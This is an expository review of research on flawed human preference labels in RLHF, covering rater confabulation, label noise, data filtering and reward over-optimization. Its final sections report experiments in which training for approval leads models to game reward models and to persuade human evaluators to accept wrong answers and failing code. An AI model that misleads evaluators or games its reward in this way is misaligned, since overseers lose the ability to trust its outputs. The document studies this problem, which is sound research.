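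The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a similar result in 1977. People choosing among four identical pairs of stockings picked the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts this study and describes a related experiment with AI answers. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of answers and explained about half of their choices. On four pairs, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected.

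Participants pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title, the "morning star", to the planet Venus. When the page instead showed the other answer, which calls Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 9% probably understates how many swaps people noticed. Eleven participants objected to at least one, and nine who never objected described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards. Many of the pairs may also have been close calls, since participants matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. People who can invent a reason for a swapped answer don't necessarily invent their reasons for ordinary choices, but a fluent and specific explanation doesn't prove what decided the choice.

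### Recovering what the labels reward

Patterns in the labels may reveal influences that raters never mention. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that compresses a set of labels into written principles, which a developer can inspect for bias. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method finds over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as that one.

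Movva and colleagues start without a list of qualities to look for. They convert both answers in a pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to describe each difference using about 4 of 32 features. An AI model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the description only if another model can use it to predict the feature in new pairs. They then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

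The analysis covered seven datasets and excluded questions with objectively correct answers. On LMArena, where users compare chatbots, an answer's chance of winning rose by 19 percentage points if it used headings, lists and bold text, and fell by 31 points if it refused the request. In Anthropic's dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Flippant jokes raised it on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in Anthropic's data. On average, predictions based on the features achieved about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing, so the features leave out some of what drives raters' choices.

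The researchers also compared the features with reasons that raters wrote for 5,000 pairs in one dataset, Community Alignment. According to an AI judge, 60.4% of the reasons matched at least one feature present in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen absent features. Because the autoencoder found these features without seeing which answer won, the result is evidence that raters usually mention real differences between the answers, though those differences may not have decided the choice.

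In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) start from a list of traits instead and use an AI model to label which answer in each pair shows more of each trait. Their measure, strength, is kappa multiplied by the share of pairs that differ on the trait. With chance agreement at 50%, this equals the share of all pairs in which raters chose the answer with more of the trait, minus the share in which they rejected it. In 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), strength was 0.17 for structured formatting, 0.16 for verbosity and 0.11 for factual correctness.

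The strength for a trait depends partly on how often the paired answers differ in it, so these figures don't show that users care more about formatting than facts. If only one pair in five differs in accuracy, the strength for correctness can't exceed 0.20, however much users care about it. Comparing groups of raters on the same trait and the same answers is safer. In the MultiPref dataset, the strength for verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts and 0.37 among non-experts, so experts were somewhat less likely to favour the wordier answer.

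Neither method can show that a feature caused a choice. Movva and colleagues found that answers in Community Alignment that mentioned sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was largely irrelevant to what users had asked. Raters who said they cared about the environment may therefore have been telling the truth. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to penalise the topic even in answers where it is relevant.

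### Asking people whether they endorse the pattern

Movva and colleagues asked three outside researchers whether the 47 features were useful, and the researchers said 41 were. Neither Movva and colleagues nor Findeis and colleagues asked the original raters whether they meant to reward those features.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked people this kind of question, but about moral dilemmas and films rather than chatbot answers. Participants made 20 choices. In one version of the experiment, the software listed three preferences it had inferred after each choice, such as a liking for emotional depth, and the participant could affirm or remove each one. The researchers then fitted one model to the choices alone and another to the choices plus this feedback.

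For moral dilemmas, the feedback improved predictions of the participants' other choices by 4.5 percentage points, so what people said about their values added information that 20 choices had not fully revealed. For films, it did not improve predictions (the change was −0.7 points, which could be chance). Participants still preferred the profile of their film tastes that used their feedback, by about one point on a six-point scale, even though it was no better at predicting what they chose. They may have recognised their own corrections or affirmed tastes they would like to have.

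A developer could try something similar with raters, for example by telling one, "When two answers contained the same facts, you picked the longer one 70% of the time. Did you mean to?" Since Wu's participants defended choices they had not made, the developer should mix in some false statements about the rater's habits. If the rater endorses the false ones as readily as the true ones, the endorsements are weak evidence of what the rater values. The statements should also describe the individual rater's habits. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters preferred paragraphs to lists, even though raters on average strongly preferred lists.

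### Changing one feature and keeping the content

Longer answers often contain more information, so raters who prefer them may be responding to the information rather than the length. An experimenter can test this by adding words to answers without adding content. If raters pick the longer answer in 65 of 100 ordinary pairs but only 50 of 100 pairs where the longer answer is padded, they were probably rewarding content. If they still pick the longer answer 65 times when it is padded, length itself is influencing them.

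Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. An AI model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites, rather than one rewrite and the original, so that any quirks of the rewriting model would affect both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

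On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features. The correlation between a feature and their choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

Ordinary preference labels may help explain why reward models favor features that people don't. In a sample of the models' training data, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. They may have been rewarding the expertise that tends to come with technical words, while the models learned to reward the words themselves.

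Lists are different because people liked them too. The models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in about 15%. If both figures refer to the same models, the human majority must have chosen the list in roughly three-quarters of pairs or more. This is fairly good evidence that presentation affects choices even when the content is similar. People might still stand by this preference, since a list may be easier to use.

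The edits did not always isolate one feature. In the paper's example for length, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one also mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, so it adds information and jargon as well as words. Someone could like or dislike it for any of these reasons. With 100 pairs per feature, the human percentages have a margin of error of up to about 10 points.

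To test whether raters intend to reward length, as well as whether it influences them, researchers would need to ask the same raters beforehand whether length should count when the content is equal, and then give them the edited pairs. A rater who said no but still picked the padded answer 65% of the time would have rewarded length against their own stated standard.

### Asking again after the consequences

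Raters usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so they guess how well it will work. An answer can earn a high rating by making them too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people change their ratings once they know the outcome.

In one experiment, 200 people shopped with the help of a chatbot. Each had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, but could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

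Half of the participants used a model trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on hindsight feedback, in which the evaluator saw a simulated outcome before judging.

| Training feedback | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

A developer could not have told from the first ratings which model was better. The two models' scores differed by 0.05 points, well within the margin of error, although one model left people with far more regrets. Between the first and second ratings, participants learned whether the advice was true. Their values probably hadn't changed, because they had been told in the experiment what to look for.

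The study used an AI model as the evaluator during training, so it is evidence about how people rate finished chatbots, not about a chatbot trained on human labels. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a suitable product had no reason to lower their rating.

Hindsight is harder to use when luck affects the outcome. In the shopping task, a television either had 8K resolution or didn't. But someone who follows sound advice to keep £5,000 in savings may regret it if no emergency occurs, and someone who gambles the money may be delighted. A rater who sees only one outcome could rate good advice poorly. Showing raters several possible outcomes and their probabilities would reduce this problem.

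Developers also can't wait years to learn how a piece of financial advice turned out, so Liang and colleagues propose simulating the consequences. They accept that the simulation may contain errors, but argue that the chatbot's answer can distort a rater's expectations and not a simulation that doesn't take the answer as input, so training doesn't reward misleading answers. It is less clear what consequences one would simulate for an essay or a poem.

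### When "helpful" means different things

Raters can also act exactly as they intend and still produce labels that shouldn't be combined, for example when some take "helpful" to mean informative and others kind or actionable. Ghafouri and colleagues call this measurement non-invariance, a term from psychometrics. A question is invariant if it measures the same thing in every group that answers it.

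Researchers can look for violations with differential item functioning analysis, which psychometricians use to find survey items that work differently across groups. They compare people from different groups who are similar overall and check whether group membership still affects responses to an item.

Suppose 100 raters from each of two countries, A and B, mark the same 20 answers as helpful or not. One answer consoles a grieving user without giving practical advice, and another explains how to register a death. Raters in country A might call both answers helpful more often just because they are more lenient. To account for this, a researcher groups all 200 raters as strict or lenient by how many of the other 18 answers they called helpful, then compares the two countries' ratings of these two answers within each group.

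| Answer | Raters | Country A: called it helpful | Country B: called it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to register a death | Strict | 20 of 40 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| How to register a death | Lenient | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Consolation | Strict | 20 of 40 (50%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Consolation | Lenient | 48 of 60 (80%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Overall, 68% of raters in country A and 62% in country B call the practical answer helpful. This gap is due entirely to leniency, since it disappears when strict and lenient raters are compared separately. For the consoling answer, the figures are 68% and 32%, and a gap of 30 points remains within each group. Strict raters' odds of calling it helpful are 1 to 1 in country A and 1 to 4 in country B. Lenient raters' odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. The odds ratio between countries is 4 in both groups, while a ratio of 1 would mean that the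 item works the same way in both countries.

The analysis detects the difference but doesn't explain it. Raters in country B may think "helpful" means practical, or they may define it as raters in country A do but doubt that this message would comfort anyone. The researcher could ask raters two narrower questions, whether the answer contains useful information and whether it is kind. If raters in both countries agree on both, they probably interpreted "helpful" differently.

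Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that personalising the model may be appropriate if raters' values differ. A developer who doesn't check this first might build two versions of a chatbot for raters who only interpreted an ambiguous word differently.

Most preference datasets are unsuitable for this analysis because only a few people judge each item. PluriHarms is more suitable because every rater scored every prompt, although they rated harmfulness rather than helpfulness. The groups being compared must also differ in how they interpret "helpful". If half the raters in each country took it to mean kind, comparing the countries would not reveal the disagreement. And if most of the 20 answers had the same problem as the consoling one, the researcher could not use them to identify equally lenient raters.

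### Could the choices be right and the reasons incomplete?

Raters' choices may be right even when they don't match the reasons raters give. People may leave out a real value because it embarrasses them, the guidelines don't mention it, or they can't put it into words. A rater who claims to care only about substance may choose lists because they are easier to read after a long day, and users may want lists for the same reason.

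Movva and colleagues found that in LMArena's votes, the losing answer often correctly refused a toxic request while the winner complied. Many of these users may have wanted the answer they voted for. Reversing the labels on 1,000 such pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (random guessing would score 25%). A developer may have good reasons to do the same, but it would be overruling the raters rather than correcting their mistakes.

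Choices alone can't show which explanation of them is right. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wanted small classes, but the choice is equally consistent with preferring names early in the alphabet. People use general knowledge to rule out the second explanation, but a standard reward model doesn't apply that knowledge when it learns from labels. The researchers cite earlier work that calls this the "inversion problem", the problem of inferring what someone wanted from what they did when habits, impulses and constraints also influenced their behavior.

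Further evidence could help explain a specific preference, such as one for lists. Researchers could tell raters that the versions with and without lists contain the same facts, then let them choose again. If the preference vanished, raters had probably mistaken formatting for information. If it survived, they might value the format itself or just want to appear consistent. A second experiment could give each person one version and measure how quickly and accurately they answered questions about it. Researchers could also let people set a default format for their own chatbot and see whether they kept it after a month.

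The clearest evidence that raters were mistaken comes from the shopping study, where ratings of the model trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point once buyers knew what they had bought. The high first ratings therefore depended on false beliefs rather than on a value the buyers hadn't stated. None of the studies described here tested length or formatting this way, so raters' preference for lists could be either a mistake or something they would defend.

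## Theory and training experiments on faulty labels

Some labeling errors largely average out in training, while others end up stronger in the model than they were in the data. The outcome depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors tend in the same direction.

### Random mistakes

Suppose a share P of careful judgements would favour answer A over answer B, but each label then flips with probability e, perhaps because raters sometimes click the wrong button. A label for A is now either an unflipped vote for A or a flipped vote for B, so the observed share is

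P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P)

which rearranges to

P′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(P − 1/2)

If 70% of careful judgements favour A and each label is flipped with probability e = 0.2, 62% of the labels will favour A. These errors shrink every majority towards 50%, but the same option keeps the majority as long as e is below 0.5.

A smaller majority takes more labels to detect. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so a lead 60% as large needs 1/0.6² (about 2.8) times as many. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a similar result for language models trained on flipped labels with a loss function that corrects for the flips. Under their assumptions, the upper bound on the model's error is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the fraction of labels flipped, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels.

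| Labels flipped | Share of the lead that remains | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

To correct for the flips, they take (1 − e) times the penalty for the recorded label, subtract e times the penalty for the opposite label, and divide by 1 − 2e. In the loan example, the original penalties were 0.26 for a label favouring A and 1.46 for one favouring B. With e at 0.2, the corrected penalties are −0.14 and 1.86. If a careful rater would pick A, the recorded label favours A 80% of the time, so the average corrected penalty is 0.8 × (−0.14) + 0.2 × 1.86 = 0.26, the same as without flips. Developers usually don't know e, so the researchers suggest trying several values and checking the results on held-out data.

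### A habit that raters share

Suppose that 20% of labels always go to the longer answer and the rest reflect careful judgement. If a share c of careful judgements favour the longer answer, it receives 0.2 + 0.8c of all labels, which is a majority whenever c is above 37.5%. For example, if only 40% of careful judgements favour the longer answer, it still gets 52% of the labels.

The habit changes only 12% of the labels on that pair, because 40% of the votes based on length would have gone to the longer answer anyway. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels is a larger change, but it leaves the longer answer with 44% of the votes, so it still loses. Collecting more data doesn't correct for the shared habit. The longer answer wins about 66% of the time with 101 labels and almost every time with 10,001.

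Training can magnify the habit. Suppose careful raters would split evenly between a plain answer and a padded one, but the habit raises the padded answer's share of the labels to 60%. The Bradley-Terry formula converts 60% to a score gap of 0.41. In the standard theory, which Chowdhury and colleagues also use, ideal training multiplies the odds of writing one answer rather than another by exp(gap/β), where β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the original model. If the model initially wrote both versions equally often, it will write the padded one 98% of the time after training with a β of 0.1, or 69% of the time with a β of 0.5. Random label flips wouldn't cause this, because the labels would still be evenly split.

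### When errors depend on the item

Both calculations assume that raters make independent errors at the same rate on every pair. In practice, the rate probably varies. For example, people miss more errors in confident answers. Suppose every pair has one better answer and raters pick the wrong one 20% of the time on average. If the rate is 20% on every pair, the majority will pick the better answer each time, given enough raters. But raters could also average 20% by being wrong 10% of the time on four-fifths of pairs and 60% of the time on the rest. The majority would then be wrong on a fifth of pairs however many raters the developer hired, and the reward model could learn to reward whatever the wrong answers in those pairs had in common.

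Errors can also be correlated across raters. If the errors in n labels have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the labels are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 100 labels are equivalent to about 17.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest stressful working conditions as one possible cause. If stress affected raters in different directions at different times, its effects would tend to average out. But if it pushed many of them towards the same kind of answer for months, averaging wouldn't remove the shift, and checks on agreement between raters wouldn't reveal it. They present this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not from those who compare chatbot answers.

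### Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

Experiments with randomly flipped labels fit the first formula fairly well. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on four preference datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the formula implies.

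The researchers call the datasets "extremely noise invariant", but expressing accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy makes the loss look small, because guessing already scores 50%. The lowest figure, 79%, came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data. If the best accuracy was 70%, that model would have scored only about 55%.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how faulty labels affect finished models. They trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its labels as correct. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of those labels and used the resulting labels to train a smaller model to write summaries or continue dialogues. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

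When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 percentage points lowered the model's win rate against its untrained version by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. One would expect this steeper decline if the number of labels needed for the same precision rises from 6 times to 25 times and then 100 times. At a 45% error rate, the trained model still won more than half of the comparisons.

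Gao and colleagues tested uniform random label flips, errors that were more common on close pairs, and random noise added to the scores. At the same error rate, all three did similar harm, so the researchers concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. But none of these errors consistently favoured one kind of answer, so the conclusion doesn't extend to a habit that raters share, such as favouring longer answers.

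They also tried dropping the pairs on which the large reward model was least confident. This helped against two of the three types of error, even when it removed more than half of the data, but not against uniform flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. The test favored filtering, though, because the same reward model supplied the correct labels, chose which pairs to drop and judged the results. Developers who need to filter human labels don't have a model that accurate.

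*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested preference labels that were flipped with a probability that depended on the item. Standard DPO got worse quickly as flips increased, while a version that estimated each pair's chance of a flip was less affected. The researchers had created the flips, so they could compare the estimates with the truth, which a developer with real labels can't do.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) compares the effects of random and systematic errors on a model trained to predict the ratings of simulated people. The model still explained more than 50% of the variation when 30% of the training ratings came from erratic raters, but less than 40% when half came from systematically biased ones. The larger share of bad raters may account for some of that difference. The biased raters scored every answer up to two points too high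 or too low, which would make no difference if they were choosing between two answers.

### Does dropping contested pairs help?

Developers often keep only the pairs on which raters agreed, which can make a reward model look better without improving it. Suppose half of the test pairs are clear and half are contested, and a model picks the raters' choice on 80% of the clear pairs and 50% of the contested ones. It scores 65% overall. If the developer removes the contested pairs from the test, the same model scores 80%.

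*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on developing a social chatbot, includes an experiment that separates the two effects. Three annotators judged how engaging the replies in each pair were. The researchers trained reward models on different selections of these labels, then tested each model against one randomly chosen label per pair and, separately, on only the pairs where all three annotators agreed.

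| Training labels | Accuracy on one random label per pair | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None of these labels | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels on every pair | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label on every pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Switching to the unanimous test raised every model's score by 8 to 12 points, whereas the choice of training labels changed scores by little more than a point. A second type of reward model, which compares two replies directly, scored 72.9% on the unanimous test after training on unanimous pairs and 72.5% after training on random labels, one per pair. The developer could therefore have bought a third as many labels and got almost the same result.

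A unanimous test set can still be useful. On it, all the trained models beat the untrained one by about 4 points, an improvement that the random labels mostly hid. The researchers warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement than judgements of engagement do.

An older experiment suggests that contested pairs can even be useful for training. Gooding and Mansoor (*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023) made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from OpenAI's summarization data. The sets contained the comparisons with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a spread of agreement levels, and a random selection. The reward model trained on the spread was the most accurate on 1,267 randomly chosen test comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the least accurate.

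The models also had different strengths. Scores from the model trained on the pairs with the highest agreement had a correlation of 0.75 with experts' ratings of whether summaries matched the facts in their source, compared with 0.35 for the model trained on the spread. For ratings of how well organised the summaries were, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.54 respectively. Pairs with high agreement may often contain one plainly bad summary, which would teach a model to spot serious faults but not to choose between two decent summaries.

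The poor result for low agreement is unsurprising because raters had split 11 to 11 on some comparisons in OpenAI's data, and a label on such a pair is close to random. The result doesn't establish that raising agreement improves a model, because the four sets contained different summaries and their difficulty varied along with the raters' agreement.

### Filtering with a reward model

Few datasets have several labels per pair, so researchers often use a model to decide which labels to trust. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's data and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair. They kept the pairs with the largest gaps, trained a second reward model on them and used that model to train a chat model.

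Their argument starts from how an ordinary label counts as a full vote for the winner, even if raters would prefer it only 60% of the time. This overstates the preference less when the preference is nearly certain. They use the score gap to estimate that certainty, but it doesn't measure whether raters agreed.

GPT-4 compared the finished models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. These are the best results the researchers found for each model:

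| Chat model | All pairs | Pairs with the largest gaps | Random selection of the same or another size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 69.9% (keeping 40%) | 61.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 89.8% (keeping 60%) | 80.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 75.0% (keeping 50%) | 68.8% |

With 512 test prompts, the gains of about 10 points are too large to be due to chance, even allowing for the choice of the best threshold. But the new reward models were no better at predicting human choices on a test set. The paper reports an increase in "calibrated accuracy", which is the average probability the model gives to the human's choice. This figure can rise when a model becomes more confident, even if it is right no more often. If a model is right 70% of the time and always gives its own choice a 60% probability, its calibrated accuracy is 54%. If it gives the same choices a 90% probability, the figure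 rises to 66%.

GPT-4's role as judge is a larger problem. When the researchers had it relabel some training pairs, it agreed with the human label on fewer than half of the pairs with the smallest gaps and 83% of the pairs with the largest. Filtering therefore removed many of the labels GPT-4 disagreed with, and GPT-4 then preferred the resulting model. People might have preferred it too, but the researchers didn't ask them.

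In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets, some with human labels and some with AI labels. The most consistent method removed a pair if most of six public reward models scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. The researchers also tried reversing the labels on those pairs instead of removing them. They then scored the trained chat models with a different reward model.

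| Dataset | Original labels | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversing suspect labels makes the dataset more accurate only if more than half of them are wrong. It also can't fix a pair with a bad prompt. Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect HelpSteer2 pairs and found that many had prompts that were only a greeting or a vague question. Removing suspect pairs may therefore have helped by getting rid of poor prompts rather than raters' mistakes.

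Other researchers have had more success with reversal. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of labels in Anthropic's dataset that conflicted with its model's predictions, and training on the new labels gave better results. This fits the table, where reversal also helped on Anthropic's data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a similar gain on its validation set from reversing the least certain 20% of labels.

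In Yeh and Li's comparison, reward models both selected the data and scored the result, so the scores may reflect biases the reward models share. When GPT-4o also judged the results, models trained after data removal won or tied 65% to 77% of comparisons with models trained on the original data. Because ties count for both models, two equally good models would each score above 50% if there were any ties. If GPT-4o called 30% of comparisons a tie, for example, each would win or tie 65%. Training on the reversed PKU-SafeRLHF labels produced a 55% win-or-tie rate even though the reward score halved.

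Using the same judge for filtering and testing doesn't guarantee a good result. When GPT-4o chose which pairs to remove and then judged the resulting models, their win-or-tie rates were only 49% on Anthropic's data and 47% on HelpSteer2. The researchers also checked GPT-4o against human judgements on 50 examples and found close agreement, but only for one dataset and one cleaning method.

### Weighting raters by reliability

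Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, combine filtering with an estimate of each rater's reliability. They use a version of the Dawid-Skene method with three possible verdicts: the first answer, the second or a tie. They drop the pairs the method classifies as ties, then give more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agreed.

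The weights from the paper's basic formula vary only moderately. With four equally reliable raters, a pair has a weight of 0.88 if they all agree, 0.59 if they split 3–1 and 0.50 if they split evenly. A unanimous pair therefore counts about one and a half times as much as a pair with a 3–1 split.

The researchers tested the method on HelpSteer2 and on MultiPref, a dataset labelled by 227 people. On each dataset, they trained two chat models with three training algorithms and compared the results with those from training on ordinary majority labels. On Arena-Hard, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to difficult requests, a Llama 3 model trained with DPO on MultiPref scored 46.6% with the method and 43.7% with majority labels. Across all 12 Arena-Hard comparisons, ten scores rose and two fell, and the median change was about 2 points.

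Reliability weighting produced its largest gain for Llama 3 trained on HelpSteer2 with a method called SimPO, raising the score from 6.1% to 26.1%. The same model had scored 36.9% before any of this training, so the weighting repaired only part of the damage, and the developer would have done better to skip the training.

Dropping pairs probably accounts for much of the improvement. The method classified 29.0% of MultiPref's pairs as ties, compared with 12.3% under ordinary voting. The Llama 3 model trained with DPO scored 43.7% on Arena-Hard with ordinary voting, 45.4% with the new labels but not the weights, and 42.5% with the weights but not the new labels. Removing the pairs on which raters had said they were least confident raised the score to 45.2%, about half of the full method's gain. A useful control would be to drop the same number of pairs, choosing those on which raters split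 most evenly, without estimating anyone's reliability.

HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in a pair's list of labels as if it were one person. If different people supplied the third label on different pairs, the method can't have measured any individual's reliability. Scores still rose on most tests, which is another reason to suspect that the gains came from something simpler than finding the best raters.

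### Has higher agreement been shown to produce better models?

None of these experiments shows that better agreement among raters improves the trained model. They change which pairs a model trains on, or how much each pair counts, but not how well raters agree about a fixed set of pairs. To test the effect of agreement, a developer could randomly assign raters to two groups that label the same pairs, one with ordinary instructions and one after calibration, and then train a copy of the same model on each group's labels.

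New raters could then compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. If they preferred one model's answers 55% of the time, about 780 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These raters should come from outside both groups, but they might still share a bias with those groups, such as a preference for padded answers. The developer would also need to check facts in the answers and, where possible, find out how well the advice worked.

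## Experiments that train a model to win raters' approval

Raters' labels may be valid for ordinary answers but not for the answers of a model trained to win their approval, because training in effect searches for answers that score highly, including those that raters approve of more than they should.

Suppose one in every 100 answers that a chatbot writes to the loan question contains an invented statistic, which persuades raters to approve bad advice. If raters judge the other 99 correctly, their labels will be 99% accurate in a test on ordinary answers. Suppose the developer then generates several answers at a time and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and that answers with the invented statistic always score above those without it. The statistic will appear in 10% of the kept answers if the developer generates 10 at a time, in 63% with 100 and in 99% with 500. With 500,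 the raters' labels on the kept answers will almost always be wrong, even though the raters are as careful as before.

### Over-optimization with a model in place of the raters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how approval and quality diverge as the search for high-scoring answers gets more intense. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of the raters and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, searched for answers that a small model scored highly, and tracked the scores that both models gave.

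Both scores rose at first. Then the true score fell while the small model's score kept rising, a stage that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as over-optimization. When the researchers picked the best of n answers, the gain in true score followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and equals √(ln n − (n − 1)/n). The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β how fast the gain erodes. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.3 for β, it works out as follows:

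| Answers generated | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by the same formula with log d in place of the second d.

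Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. Ordinary noise in the reward model would make true quality rise more slowly than the score, but wouldn't make it fall. For example, if the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, answers that score 2 points above average will be 1 point better than average, on average.

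Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, which don't train a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for length did not help and may have made the problem worse.

These experiments cover the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from, but not the gap between those labels and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. To study the second gap, researchers need real people and answers whose correctness they can establish separately.

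### An experiment with real evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran such an experiment on two tasks whose answers could be marked right or wrong. In the first, a model answered a two-choice question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words) and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. In the second, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its tests. Each program had 34 tests on average.

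The researchers trained the question-answering model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, in two ways. One used a task-specific reward model, fitted to people's judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of question. The other used a general reward model, fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to fit a reward model for programming, so they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter coding model for passing the two simplest tests.

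People then judged the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training. The 35 evaluators for question answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They earned between $1 and $9, depending on whether they were right and how confident they said they were. No evaluator knew which version of the model had produced an answer, and none saw the same question twice.

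| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 per task. If each answer was judged once, the margin of error on each increase is about 13 points, so all three increases are probably real, though their sizes are uncertain.

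To see what the first column means for someone relying on approval, suppose half of all answers are right and evaluators approve 80% of those. Before training, they also approve 41.0% of the wrong answers, so 66% of approved answers are right (0.80 / (0.80 + 0.41)). After training, they approve 65.1% of the wrong answers, and the share falls to 55%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from picking answers at random.

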